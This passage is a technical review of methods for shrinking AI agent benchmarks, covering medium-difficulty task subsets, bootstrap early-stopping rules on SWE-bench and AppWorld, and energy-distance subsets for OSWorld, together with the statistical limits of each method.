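| USACO | 307 | 93 | 70% | $39 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 44% | $10 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 67% | $44 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 68% | $189 |

Running one agent on only the medium-difficulty tasks in the six benchmarks with cost data would cost about $276, instead of $723 for all the tasks. Ndzomga assumed that every task costs the same, but failed attempts tend to cost more than successful ones, so the saving is probably larger on benchmarks where most of the removed tasks are hard.

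Choosing the subset requires running the first agents on every task. Ndzomga estimates that this cold start takes 5 to 10 full runs for a usable first choice of tasks and about 15 for a stable one. If a developer pays for *n* full runs only to choose the subset, and the subset removes a share *r* of the tasks, the savings cover that expense after *n*/*r* further runs on the subset. For Verified Mini, the savings would cover 15 full runs at $163 each after 26 more agents. The developer pays nothing extra if it needed the full runs anyway or can use public ones, so Ndzomga asks leaderboards to publish a single file with one row for each agent-task pair.

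### Leading agents and jumps in capability

A task that half of all agents pass is easy for the best agents. Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty therefore mainly helps distinguish agents in the middle of the leaderboard, while developers often care most about those at the top.

A high rank correlation across a whole leaderboard is weak evidence that a subset ranks the top agents correctly. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, compared the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 45 pairs, even using all 89 tasks. A subset of 39 tasks would be unlikely to distinguish them. Huang and Shen (2026), in *ParEvalLayer*, make the related point about Ndzomga's study that a subset can preserve a leaderboard's ranking without showing whether there is enough evidence to choose between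 two particular agents.

Dong and colleagues also tried giving every task medium difficulty. They used ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which agents earn points instead of passing or failing. For each contest, they set a pass mark that half of the 46 models released by the end of 2025 had reached. With these marks, the top ten of the 46 models were statistically tied, and so were the top ten of the 95 later models. Using six pass marks per contest separated the later top ten into three groups. This suggests that a subset meant to rank the leaders needs some tasks that most earlier agents failed, and the medium rule removes those tasks.

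The problem gets worse when capability jumps. In the invented benchmark, D and E differ by 13 points on the full set but by only 3 on the 20 medium tasks, less than the value of one task. CORE-Bench Hard saw a similar jump. On Princeton University's leaderboard, no agent using the leaderboard's own CORE-Agent scaffold scores above 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 77.8% in the Claude Code scaffold, or 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand, and the team declared the benchmark solved. An agent at 95.5% fails about two of the 45 tasks, so the 15 formerly medium tasks no longer distinguish it from another strong agent.

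Ndzomga's test on later agents covers only three and a half months on Terminal-Bench. Capability rose gradually enough in that period for the old medium-difficulty tasks to keep working. Ndzomga acknowledges that a sudden jump in capability could invalidate those tasks and make a new run of the full benchmark necessary.

Choosing tasks separately for each agent would avoid part of this problem. Bulut simulated a test on SWE-bench Verified that picks each task based on the agent's results so far, so strong agents soon get hard tasks. After 25 tasks, the agents' estimated abilities correlated at 0.98 with estimates from all 500 tasks. But the task difficulties came from 166 full runs, far more than most agent benchmarks have.

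### Keeping the subset up to date

Ndzomga recommends that benchmark operators use existing full runs to select the tasks with pass rates of 30% to 70%. If fewer than 10% of the tasks qualify, the operator should widen the band to 25–75%, then up to 15–85%. New agents run only the selected tasks, and the operator publishes their ranking without the raw scores. Anyone who needs a score should use the ridge prediction with a confidence interval, and refit the weights after every 5 to 10 new agents. The task set stays fixed until occasional full runs show that rho has fallen below 0.75.

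That threshold is low, because random subsets of the same size averaged a rho of at least 0.78 on every benchmark except SciCode. The medium tasks could therefore become less useful than a random subset long before an operator replaced them. Checking rho also requires full runs of several new agents, because a rank correlation based on three or four agents means very little. Under a stricter check, the operator would compare the medium tasks with random subsets on the same full runs, and select tasks again when the medium ones no longer do better.

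Ndzomga also defends publishing only rankings, arguing that a full-set score is already a poor measure of capability because benchmark tasks are not a representative sample of real work, graders make mistakes, and the scaffold affects the result. A distortion that stretches or shifts every score equally leaves the ranking intact, but grading errors do not affect all agents equally. Dong and colleagues examined the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified after other researchers had rechecked their passing solutions with stricter tests. The corrections reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of adjacent agents that had not been tied, about as many as removing the same share of passes at random would have reversed. Rankings are therefore more reliable than scores for agents that are far apart, but not for close neighbours. A developer who has to meet a fixed target, such as passing 80% of the tasks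 before a release, still needs a score.

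## Replaying public leaderboards: how many tasks show which agent is better

A developer deciding whether to replace one agent with another needs to know whether the new agent would score higher on the full benchmark, not either agent's exact score. In July 2026, Huang measured how many tasks it takes to tell, using per-task results from completed runs on SWE-bench Lite, SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench and AppWorld, a benchmark on which agents operate apps by writing code. It took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld and 90% on SWE-bench Verified, while even 95% was not enough on SWE-bench Lite.

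### From a finished record to a verdict

The agents had already attempted the tasks, so Huang could shuffle the tasks, hide the results for all but the first part, and check whether the visible results gave the same answer as the full record. Huang did this for each comparison with 500 different orders (2,000 on τ-bench), checking at every 5% step from 5% to 95% of the tasks.

Each comparison tests whether agent A beats agent B by more than a chosen margin. A's lead is its score minus B's, or the average of the paired differences described earlier. The full benchmark's verdict is "better" if A's lead over all the tasks exceeds the margin and "not better" otherwise. With a margin of zero, a single task can decide the verdict. Huang also tried margins of 5 and 10 percentage points, for developers who would switch agents only for a clear improvement. Each pair of agents gives two comparisons,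 because either agent could lead by more than the margin.

A partial run can end with either verdict or leave the comparison unresolved. Huang's main rule gives a verdict only if the visible tasks pass two checks.

The coverage check requires the visible tasks to represent every group under the rule described earlier. Huang grouped the SWE-bench tasks by repository, the τ-bench tasks by domain (airline, retail and telecom), and the AppWorld tasks by dataset split and difficulty. The check guards against judging A better based on one repository where it happens to be strong, when the other repositories would reverse the verdict.

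The other check uses the bootstrap, a way to estimate how much a result depends on which tasks were in the sample. It draws a new sample of the same size from the visible tasks, with replacement, so some tasks can appear several times and others not at all. A's lead is recalculated on each of 200 such resamples (500 on τ-bench). The verdict is "better" if A's lead on the visible tasks exceeds the margin and is at or below the margin in at most 5% of the resamples. It is "not better" if A's lead on the visible tasks is at or below the margin and exceeds it in at most 5% of the resamples.

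Suppose 100 tasks are visible. Agent A alone passes 17 of them, agent B alone passes 5, and the two get the same result on the other 78, so A leads by 12 points. A is tied or behind in fewer than 1% of resamples, so the verdict at zero margin is "better". A's lead is 5 points or less in about 8% of resamples, so the comparison is unresolved at a 5-point margin.

Huang counts a share of the tasks as sufficient if it meets four targets:

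- Wrong "better" verdicts occur in at most 5% of the comparisons in which the full benchmark's verdict is "not better".
- Wrong "not better" verdicts occur in at most 5% of the comparisons in which the full verdict is "better".
- Verdicts without the required coverage occur in at most 5% of all comparisons.
- At most 25% of all comparisons remain unresolved.

The smallest share that meets all four is the minimum sufficient task budget.

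### The budgets depend on how close the agents are to the margin

In a follow-up a month later, Huang and Shen applied the same rule to OSWorld-Verified, a version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget for each benchmark. The number of tasks is how many a typical pair of agents had in common.

| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks | Pairs within 5 points | Zero margin | 5-point margin | 10-point margin |
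|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 18 | 585 | 16% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 8 | 359 | 4% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| τ-bench | 4 | 278 | 17% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 496 | 23% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 24 | 300 | 28% | none up to 95% | 55% | 35% |

A comparison is hard to settle when A's lead is close to the margin. Of the 276 pairs of agents on Lite, 77 differ by 5 points or less and only 45 by between 5 and 10. At zero margin, an almost tied pair gives two hard comparisons, since either agent could be slightly ahead. At a 10-point margin, the answer to both is clearly "not better". The comparisons on Lite therefore get easier as the margin grows, and the budget falls to 55% and then 35%. On τ-bench the budget rises, probably because three of the six pairs differ by between 5 and 10 points, close to the larger margins.

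The budgets also depend on whether hard comparisons can be left undecided. When Huang required a verdict on every comparison, with tasks spread over the same groups, AppWorld needed 50% of its tasks (293) instead of 15% (88).

Some of these budgets only just meet the target for unresolved comparisons. Huang and Shen report that 24.2% of comparisons on Verified are unresolved at 90% of the tasks, with an interval of 20% to 28%. For τ-bench at 25% of the tasks, the interval is 7% to 44%. AppWorld is the only benchmark whose whole interval lies below 25%.

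### A quarter of SWE-bench Verified

Huang's record for Verified has 13 agents, which form 78 pairs and so 156 comparisons. Replaying each comparison in 500 task orders gives 78,000 runs at each budget. At a quarter of the tasks, or about 124, the rule met its targets for wrong verdicts and coverage at zero margin, but it left 93.64% of the runs, about 73,000, without a verdict.

Huang's way of calculating the error rate almost guarantees a low figure. Unresolved comparisons stay in the denominator and never count as errors, so a rule that never gave a verdict would have an error rate of zero. Huang's rate could not have exceeded 6.36% even if every verdict had been wrong, and it would have been below 5% if three-quarters had been wrong.

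The real verdicts were much better than that. In reruns with different numbers of resamples, Huang found no error rate above 1.40% on any benchmark. But if 1.40% of all comparisons on Verified were wrong at this budget, more than a fifth of the verdicts given would be wrong. A developer who reads that a partial run is "wrong less than 2% of the time" also needs to know how often it gives a verdict.

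Unresolved comparisons also use up the savings. Suppose a developer already has full results for the current agent, runs a new one on part of the benchmark, and finishes the run whenever the comparison is unresolved. On AppWorld, 15% of the tasks leave 20.6% of comparisons unresolved, so the average run covers

15% + 20.6% × 85% = 32.5% of the tasks.

On Verified, starting with a quarter of the tasks gives

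25% + 93.64% × 75% = 95.2%,

which saves almost nothing.

#### One Flask task

Close scores can't explain most of the unresolved comparisons on Verified, where 69% of agent pairs differ by more than 10 points. The share is nearly the same (71%) on AppWorld, where 88 tasks were enough.

The coverage check is a more likely cause. For a run of 125 of the 500 tasks in Verified, it requires 57 from Django, 18 from the mathematics library SymPy, 11 from Sphinx and so on, for a total of 122. That total includes one task each from the plotting library seaborn and from Flask. Verified has only 2 seaborn tasks and 1 Flask task, according to *SWE-ABS* (2026), so their proportional shares would be half a task and a quarter of a task.

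If the order spreads the larger repositories evenly but places the Flask and seaborn tasks at random, the one Flask task is in the first quarter only 25% of the time. At least 75% of the comparisons would then stay unresolved, regardless of the agents' results. Also requiring at least one of the two seaborn tasks raises that minimum to 89%, slightly below the 93.64% that Huang found. Even with three-quarters of the tasks visible, the Flask task would still be missing a quarter of the time, and the comparisons left unresolved as a result would equal the whole allowance.

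This explanation fits Huang's other results. Verified needs 90% of its tasks at all three margins, even though the margin changes which pairs are hard. Loosening the bootstrap cutoff from 5% to 10% still does not make it an early-stopping benchmark. Huang also notes that repository coverage rose as the share of tasks run went from 75% to 90%, the same range in which the unresolved rate fell below the target. The 90% figure therefore probably reflects how the coverage rule treats very small repositories more than how many tasks are needed to tell the agents apart.

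### Why 285 of Lite's 300 tasks were not enough

On Lite, 55.92% of comparisons were unresolved at zero margin with a quarter of the tasks, and 29.7% with three-quarters. Adding 60 more tasks, to reach 95% of the set, lowered the rate only to 27.25%.

The bootstrap helps explain why. Suppose that in the first 285 tasks, A has passed 32 that B failed and B has passed 23 that A failed, so A is 9 tasks ahead with 15 left. A is practically certain to finish ahead, because B would have to gain at least 9 tasks on A in the last 15 to change the result, and B has been the only one to pass just 8% of the tasks so far. Yet about one resample in eight shows A tied or behind, so the rule leaves the comparison unresolved.

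Resampling with replacement treats the 285 tasks as a sample from an unlimited supply, when only 15 more remain. The finite-population correction described earlier would multiply the standard error by 0.22 here. Without it, the rule requires a lead more than four times as large as is needed to predict which agent leads on the full set. Even with results from all 300 tasks, the rule would leave many close pairs unresolved.

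The same problem appears on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the replay had no coverage check because the public files don't divide the tasks into the groups the check needs. Huang and Shen replayed 72 comparisons on the benchmark's 89 tasks and found that about 36% were still unresolved after 95% of the tasks had been run, with only about four left. Fewer than 1% of the verdicts that should have been "not better" came out as "better", and none that should have been "better" came out as "not better".

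Huang did test a rule that accounts for the number of tasks left. The rule is very cautious because it relies on a mathematical bound that holds for any pattern of results. It met the targets only on AppWorld, at 75% of the tasks. A bootstrap with the finite-population correction would be a fairer test of how early a partial run can predict the result on the full set.

#### When the full benchmark can't settle the question either

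Leaving the close pairs unresolved makes more sense if the developer wants to know which agent is better at this kind of work, not just which would score higher on these 300 tasks. Even running the full benchmark often can't show which of two close agents is better at the work in general.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared neighbouring agents in the top thirty on Verified using McNemar's test, which checks whether chance could explain the split on tasks where two agents get different results. It found no significant difference in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs, nor in any neighbouring pair on Lite. On the 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench, where the 24 leading agents score between 0.2% and 52.6%, it found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

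The top ten agents on Verified span only 3.6 points, and Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of them in 45 pairwise comparisons. Their test would usually have detected a gap of about 6.3 points. Huang's 13 agents are much more spread out, so the budgets for Verified are of little use for comparing the leaders. At zero margin, a partial run that ranks two of those leaders in the same order as the full benchmark may only be reproducing an order that was due to chance.

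*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and reached a similar conclusion about methods that stop early. Separating models with close scores may take almost the full benchmark. Ignoring differences smaller than a set margin therefore makes the comparison cheaper and more useful, because a developer who would not switch agents for a 1-point gain does not need to run the tasks required to detect one.

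### Running the cheapest tasks first

Tasks differ greatly in cost, so a developer on a limited budget might run the cheapest ones first. Huang tested this on τ-bench, whose public files record the cost of each attempt. Huang sorted the tasks by their cost for agent A and used the cheapest quarter to give a verdict on every comparison.

The cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.51% of the agent's total cost, but none of the verdicts based on them had the required coverage of the three domains. At a 5-point margin, one agent was better in five comparisons on the full benchmark, and the cheapest tasks wrongly gave "not better" in four of them. At a 10-point margin, one agent was better in two comparisons, and the cheapest tasks missed both.

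The wrong verdicts are stronger evidence against sorting tasks by cost than the lack of coverage is. Even a random quarter of the tasks, which favours neither agent, failed the strict coverage check 99.96% of the time on both Lite and AppWorld. Sorting by cost can bias the comparison towards one agent. Cheap tasks tend to be short, and if both agents pass most of them, they add zeros to the paired difference and shrink the better agent's lead. That would explain why comparisons on the cheap tasks missed real improvements at the larger margins.

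The 12 comparisons involved only four agents, so one agent with an unusual pattern of costs could account for much of the result. The rule also could not leave a comparison unresolved, so Huang's result does not show how many of the wrong verdicts a bootstrap check would have prevented. A developer would also have to sort the tasks by estimated cost, since an agent's actual spending is known only after it has run them. The result is a good reason to check before running the cheapest tasks first, but it doesn't show how often the method fails on other benchmarks.

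### From a replay to a new run

Huang's budgets come from reordering the recorded results of agents that have already run, so they do not predict how a new agent will compare with those agents. The results on the visible tasks and the full-benchmark verdict also come from the same attempts. If two closely matched agents ran again, the full verdict might reverse.

The replay applies the rule once at each budget, as if the developer had chosen that budget in advance. A developer who instead checks a live run after every 5% of the tasks and stops at the first verdict is more likely to get a false one, because any of up to 19 checks could produce it by chance. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend fixing the number of checks beforehand and using a stricter cutoff at each, so that the chance of a false difference over the whole run stays at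 5%. Huang and Shen acknowledge that their rule would need a similar correction before anyone used it to stop live runs.

The budgets also depend on Huang's choice of targets and rules. On AppWorld, the smallest sufficient budget is 10% of the tasks with a bootstrap cutoff of 10%, and 25% of the tasks with a cutoff of 2%. On Lite, 75% of the tasks are sufficient at zero margin if the rule requires one fewer task from each repository, but still at least one. Grouping the tasks by both repository and difficulty instead leaves most comparisons unresolved at that budget.

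Distributing the tasks differently can help too. With Neyman allocation, which takes more tasks from the groups with the most varied results, 75% of the tasks were also enough on Lite at zero margin, and 25% were enough at a 10-point margin. But Huang calculated the variation from the full record, which a developer would not yet have.

The weight given to each group of tasks can change which agent scores higher. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculated scores on Verified with equal weight for each of the 12 repositories, so that the single Flask task counted as much as all 231 Django tasks. This changed the gap by at least 1 point in 38 of the 45 pairs among the top ten agents, and by at least 5 points in 7 pairs. Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, while the TRAE agent with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 78.0% and overtook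 it. A developer who works mostly in one kind of repository could reasonably choose different weights, and would then need to replay the records with those weights to find out how many tasks are enough.

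## Computer-use benchmarks: choosing tasks that reproduce the pattern of results

Ndzomga's medium-difficulty tasks rank agents well but do not estimate their full-set scores. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues tried to choose subsets that do both, so that an agent's plain average on the subset would be close to its full-set score. They built the subsets for cua-speedrun, a system that compares the speed and cost of computer-use agents on identical virtual machines.

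| Benchmark | Full set | Subset | Times smaller | Calibration agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 295 | 50 | 5.9 | 9 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 63 | 52 | 1.2 | 7 |
| CUA-World | 143 | 26 | 5.5 | 7 |
| MyPCBench | 184 | 38 | 4.8 | not listed |

Three of these cuts go well beyond the 2 to 3.5 times that Hugging Face had estimated for agent benchmarks.

Two of the full sets are smaller than the published benchmarks. OSWorld has 369 tasks, and Aggarwal and colleagues kept the 295 that three reviewers all agreed did not depend on live public websites, which can change between runs. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of 108 tasks, 45 more than are in the full set, so the 52 selected tasks are slightly less than half of the published benchmark. The check for live websites does not explain why those 45 are missing, because OSWorld 2.0 hosts its own copies of the sites it uses.

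The subset scores therefore estimate performance on 295 and 63 tasks, and they may differ more from scores on the published benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 scored 87.6% on the 50 OSWorld tasks at low effort and 91.6% at high effort. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports an OSWorld score of 83.4% for the same model. The choice of tasks, the scaffold and the effort setting could each account for some of the difference.

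### Matching the pattern of passes and failures

Aggarwal and colleagues describe each task by two numbers per calibration agent, its partial credit from 0 to 1 and whether it completed the task fully (1 or 0). With nine agents, each OSWorld task becomes a list of 18 numbers. The distance between two tasks is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their lists, so two tasks are close together when each agent scored similarly on both.

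The energy distance measures how far the subset's mixture of tasks is from that of the full set. In words, it is

2 × (average distance between a subset task and a full-set task) − (average distance between two subset tasks) − (average distance between two full-set tasks),

divided by the average distance between two different tasks in the full set. For a subset *S* of *K* tasks out of *N*, with *D*ᵢⱼ the distance between tasks *i* and *j* and *D̄* the average used for the division, this is

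E(*S*) = (1/*D̄*) × [(2/*KN*) Σ *D*ᵢⱼ − (1/*K*²) Σ *D*ᵢᵢ′ − (1/*N*²) Σ *D*ⱼⱼ′],

where *i* and *i*′ run over the subset and *j* and *j*′ over the full set.

The last term is the same for every subset, so the choice depends on the other two. *Statistical Undersampling with Mutual Information and Support Points* (2024), which uses the formula to shrink datasets, explains that making the first term small brings the chosen points close to the data, while subtracting the second favours points that are spread out. Without the second term, the best subset could be a cluster of nearly identical tasks from the middle of the benchmark. *Support points* (2016) justifies choosing representative points this way by the fact that the energy distance is zero only when the two mixtures are the same.

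#### An example with six tasks

Suppose two agents have run six pass-or-fail tasks, and the subset should have three.

| Tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | pass | pass |
| 3 and 4 | pass | fail |
| 5 and 6 | fail | fail |

Agent A scores 67% on the full set and agent B scores 33%. Partial credit and full completion are the same number here, so each task needs only one number per agent. With A's score first, tasks 1 and 2 are at (1, 1), tasks 3 and 4 at (1, 0), and tasks 5 and 6 at (0, 0). The distance is 1 between tasks 1 and 3 and between tasks 3 and 5, and √2 (about 1.41) between tasks 1 and 5.

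If the search starts with tasks 1, 2 and 3, the average distance from a subset task to a full-set task is 0.759. It is 0.444 within the subset and 0.759 within the full set, counting each task's zero distance to itself. The average between different tasks is 0.910, so the energy distance is

(2 × 0.759 − 0.444 − 0.759)/0.910 = 0.35.

The search then tries swapping each task in the subset for each task outside it. Apart from swaps between identical tasks, there are three kinds.

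| Subset | A's score | B's score | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (start) | 100% | 67% | 0.35 |
| 1, 3, 4 (task 4 replaces 2) | 100% | 33% | 0.24 |
| 1, 2, 5 (task 5 replaces 3) | 67% | 67% | 0.24 |
| 1, 3, 5 (task 5 replaces 2) | 67% | 33% | 0 |

The last exchange lowers the energy distance most and leaves one task of each kind in the subset. No further exchange can lower the distance, so the search stops.

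The energy distance depends on which agents pass each task, as well as on their overall scores. Agents A and B each score 50% on a pair of tasks if only A passes one and only B passes the other. They also each score 50% if both pass one task and both fail the other. A new agent could do well on one of these pairs and badly on the other, so matching the pattern of results should make a subset less likely to fit the calibration agents' scores by coincidence.

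#### The search on OSWorld

When choosing 50 of 295 tasks, there are 50 × 245 = 12,250 ways to swap a chosen task for an unchosen one at each step. Aggarwal and colleagues make the best swap and repeat until no swap helps. This search can stop even though a better subset exists, so they run it from up to 100 starting subsets and keep the best result. To vary the starting subsets, they order the tasks along the main direction in which their results differ and pick tasks at even intervals.

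Some agents had attempted only part of CUA-World, so Aggarwal and colleagues use a different version of the method for it. They measure the energy distance between each agent's scores on the selected tasks and all its recorded scores, then average the distances over the agents. This matches each agent's distribution of scores but not which agents passed the same tasks.

### Choosing the size by the stability of the ranking

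Aggarwal and colleagues choose the number of tasks using leave-one-agent-out testing. They remove each agent in turn and use its average on the selected tasks to estimate its full-set score. They then calculate Spearman's rho between the estimates and the true scores, and choose the smallest *K* for which rho is at least 0.95 at *K* − 1, *K* and *K* + 1 tasks. On OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, both partial credit and full completion must meet this standard. Checking the neighbouring sizes guards against choosing one that ranks the agents well only by chance.

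The standard is stricter when there are fewer agents. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of *m* agents lowers rho by 12/(*m*(*m*² − 1)). With nine agents, each separate swap lowers rho by 0.017, so three swaps leave it at exactly 0.95. With seven agents, one swap lowers rho to 0.964 and two lower it to 0.929, so the rule permits only one.

Close scores between agents may help explain why OSWorld 2.0 kept 52 of its 63 tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports partial-credit scores on all 108 tasks of 49.5% for GPT-5.5 and 48.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 22.3% for MiniMax M3 and 21.5% for Qwen 3.7-Plus. Versions of all four models were among the seven calibration agents. If their scores on the 63 tasks were about as close, the subset would have had to rank at least one of these pairs correctly to satisfy the rule, and separating agents less than a point apart takes nearly all the tasks. A developer who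 would accept nearly equal agents changing places could probably use fewer tasks.

### Results for held-out agents

The table gives the results for partial-credit scores at the chosen sizes and their neighbours.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Spearman's rho | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 49 | 0.967 | 4.36 points |
| OSWorld | **50** | 0.983 | 2.16 points |
| OSWorld | 51 | 1.000 | 4.21 points |
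| OSWorld 2.0 | 51 | 0.964 | 1.70 points |
| OSWorld 2.0 | **52** | 0.964 | 1.33 points |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 53 | 0.964 | 0.74 points |
| CUA-World | 25 | 0.964 | 7.43 points |
| CUA-World | **26** | 1.000 | 5.12 points |
| CUA-World | 27 | 1.000 | 2.10 points |

For comparison, Aggarwal and colleagues drew 300 random subsets, each with 50 OSWorld tasks spread across difficulty levels. Their average score error was 4.02 points, nearly twice the energy method's 2.16. The paper reports no held-out errors for MyPCBench.

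The nine agents spent 6.6 times less time on the 50 tasks than on all 295 (15.1% of the total). The 50 tasks make up 16.9% of the full set, so they were slightly shorter than average. These times exclude setting up the virtual machines and grading the results.

The subset also estimated agents' speed better than the stratified random subsets did, although it was selected using only scores. The average error in an agent's mean time per task was 31 seconds, compared with 51 for the random subsets. On the full set, three of the nine agents offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and speed, meaning that no other agent was both at least as accurate and at least as fast. cua-speedrun is meant to identify these agents, but the held-out estimates identified only two of the three.

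### How much of the accuracy is luck

The energy method's error of 2.16 points at 50 tasks is much lower than its error at 49 or 51. One task is only 2% of a 50-task subset, so adding or removing one should barely change the accuracy of a stable method. But the search starts over at each size and may choose quite different tasks. The method's average error over the three sizes is 3.6 points, only slightly better than the 4.02 points for stratified random choice, and at 49 and 51 tasks it did slightly worse than stratified random choice. For a new agent, an error of about 4 points is a safer expectation than 2.

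The rank correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the subset size because rho was at least 0.95 at that size, so the same results aren't an independent test of the choice. Rho is also a coarse measure with only nine agents. Values of 0.967, 0.983 and 1.000 correspond to two, one and no swaps between neighbours in the ranking. The agents range from Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, a small open model, to Claude Sonnet 5, and such a wide range makes them easier to rank. At 51 tasks the subset ranked every agent correctly, but its average score error was nearly twice as large as at 50.

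The test may be too harsh in one respect, because each held-out agent's estimate comes from a different subset, chosen without that agent. In practice, every agent runs the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them more reliable.

The OSWorld 2.0 subset contains 52 of the 63 tasks (83%), so its close agreement with the full set is unsurprising. An error of 1.33 points on the full set corresponds to a gap of 7.6 points between the subset score and the score on the 11 tasks left out. There is also little sign that careful selection helped. The error for full completion was 2.03 points, while a random subset of the same size would miss by about 1.9 points on average for an agent that completes 20% of the full set.

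#### Four methods at 32 tasks

Aggarwal and colleagues also compared four methods on OSWorld with only 32 tasks, again holding out each of the nine agents in turn.

| Method | Error, partial credit | Error, full completion |
|---|---|---|
| Energy distance | 4.50 points | 4.34 points |
| Random, spread across difficulty levels | 5.05 points | 5.11 points |
| Random | 5.88 points | 6.01 points |
| Based on item response theory | 7.94 points | 8.21 points |

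Choosing random tasks spread across difficulty levels gave more than half of the energy method's improvement over plain random choice. The energy method was still ahead by 0.55 points for partial credit and 0.77 for full completion, but those gaps could easily change at 31 or 33 tasks, since results swing by more than 2 points between neighbouring subset sizes.

The method based on item response theory had only eight calibration agents in each round. Eight results per task give a very rough estimate of difficulty, and if all eight agents passed or all eight failed, the results reveal only that the task's difficulty is outside their range. Errors in the difficulty estimates carry over into the predicted score. The energy method uses the subset average directly, which may be why it worked better with so few agents. The poor result here isn't evidence against item response theory with more data,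 such as the 166 runs on which Bulut's simulation was based.

#### Searching for a better method

In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues asked a coding agent to invent better ways to choose 32 of 107 OSWorld 2.0 tasks and estimate the full score from them. The agent had results from six models. After each attempt, it saw how well its method predicted each model's score from the other five models' results, and could then revise the method. A seventh model's results stayed hidden from the agent.

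Over 34 candidate methods, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Each round of testing had properly held out a model, but the coding agent repeatedly used the results to revise the method and so fitted it to those six models.

The energy method could have a milder form of the same problem. Aggarwal and colleagues say they chose it after several rounds of leave-one-agent-out testing, so the held-out agents had some influence on the choice. The method has few settings to adjust, which limits this effect, but its reported errors are still probably a little too low.

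#### The subset that developers actually run

After choosing the subset size, Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the selection with all the calibration agents to get the 50 published tasks. This uses the most data but leaves no agent to test those tasks on.

A full run of a newer agent would provide that test. GPT-6 Astra was not a calibration agent, and running it at low effort on the other 245 OSWorld tasks would cost about $130, at $0.53 per task in model calls. Because Astra is stronger than most of the calibration agents, the run would also test whether the subset still works as agents improve. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the subsets may need to be validated again as capabilities change.

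### Five runs of GPT-6 Astra

Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on the 50 OSWorld tasks. It averaged 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs.

| Result over five runs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Full credit every time | 42 |
| Full credit in four runs | 2 |
| Never full credit | 6 |

All the variation came from two tasks. Astra scored 91.6% in four runs and 87.6% in one, a difference of exactly two tasks, so it must have failed both in the same run. Its score on each of the other 48 tasks was the same in every run, including the partial credit on the six it never completed.

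Weaker agents are less consistent from run to run. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran several agents three times on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 70.2% of tasks on an average run but 61.2% in all three, and GPT-5 passed 57.6% on average but 45.4% in all three. Astra fully completed 87.2% of its 50 tasks on average, and its five runs imply that it would complete 85.6% every time if run three times. Repeating runs of an agent with a score near the maximum therefore reveals little, because most of its results don't change.

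But even a small change matters when the leading agents are this close. The top 15 of the 56 configurations that Aggarwal and colleagues tested scored between 87.6% and 91.6%, the same range as Astra's five runs. Four of them tied at 91.6%, including Claude Opus 5 at high effort and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort. Most of the 15 ran only once, so two unstable tasks could move an agent from the top of this group to the bottom.

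Larger sets reduce the effect of each unstable task. On *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle individual parts of an interface, four models each ran 278 tasks twice in two setups. No pass rate changed by more than 1.4 points, or about four tasks, and the main rankings stayed the same.

The standard deviation of 1.8 points also does not include error from the choice of tasks, since all five runs used the same 50. For an agent that passes 91% of OSWorld, the score on a random 50 of the 295 tasks has a standard error of 3.7 points, about twice as large. A well-chosen subset may have a smaller error. Even so, a tie on the subset does not mean that two agents would tie on the full set. If they get different results on 6% of the 295 tasks, the gap between their scores on a random 50 has a standard error of about 3.2 points.

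#### The six tasks that Astra never completed

When an agent fails a task the same way five times, that suggests a lasting cause rather than bad luck. The task may be too hard for the agent, but the instructions or the grader could also be flawed. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 57 OSWorld attempts marked as failures and judged 10 of those verdicts wrong. In eight, the agent had done the task in a way the grader did not accept. The other two involved broken tasks, such as one that asked for the battery level on a virtual machine without a battery.

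Those attempts came from a sample of three agents' failures. The share of wrong verdicts could be higher among the failures of agents that score near the maximum, because an agent that can do every properly graded task would fail only the badly graded ones.

Unclear instructions can have the same effect. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check, the share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

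At least one of the six tasks that Astra had not fully completed before is possible. In another five runs, with a faster connection to the virtual machine, Astra fully completed 45 different tasks at least once, one more than before. The remaining tasks can't distinguish between the leading agents unless one of those agents passes, and if the tasks' graders are faulty, a pass might be weak evidence of ability.

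The energy method keeps such tasks, along with the 42 that Astra always passes, because it reproduces the full set's mixture of easy and hard tasks. This works well for estimating a score but poorly for comparing leading agents, since most of the money goes on tasks that they all pass or all fail. No selection method can distinguish the leading agents if the benchmark has too few tasks on which their results differ.

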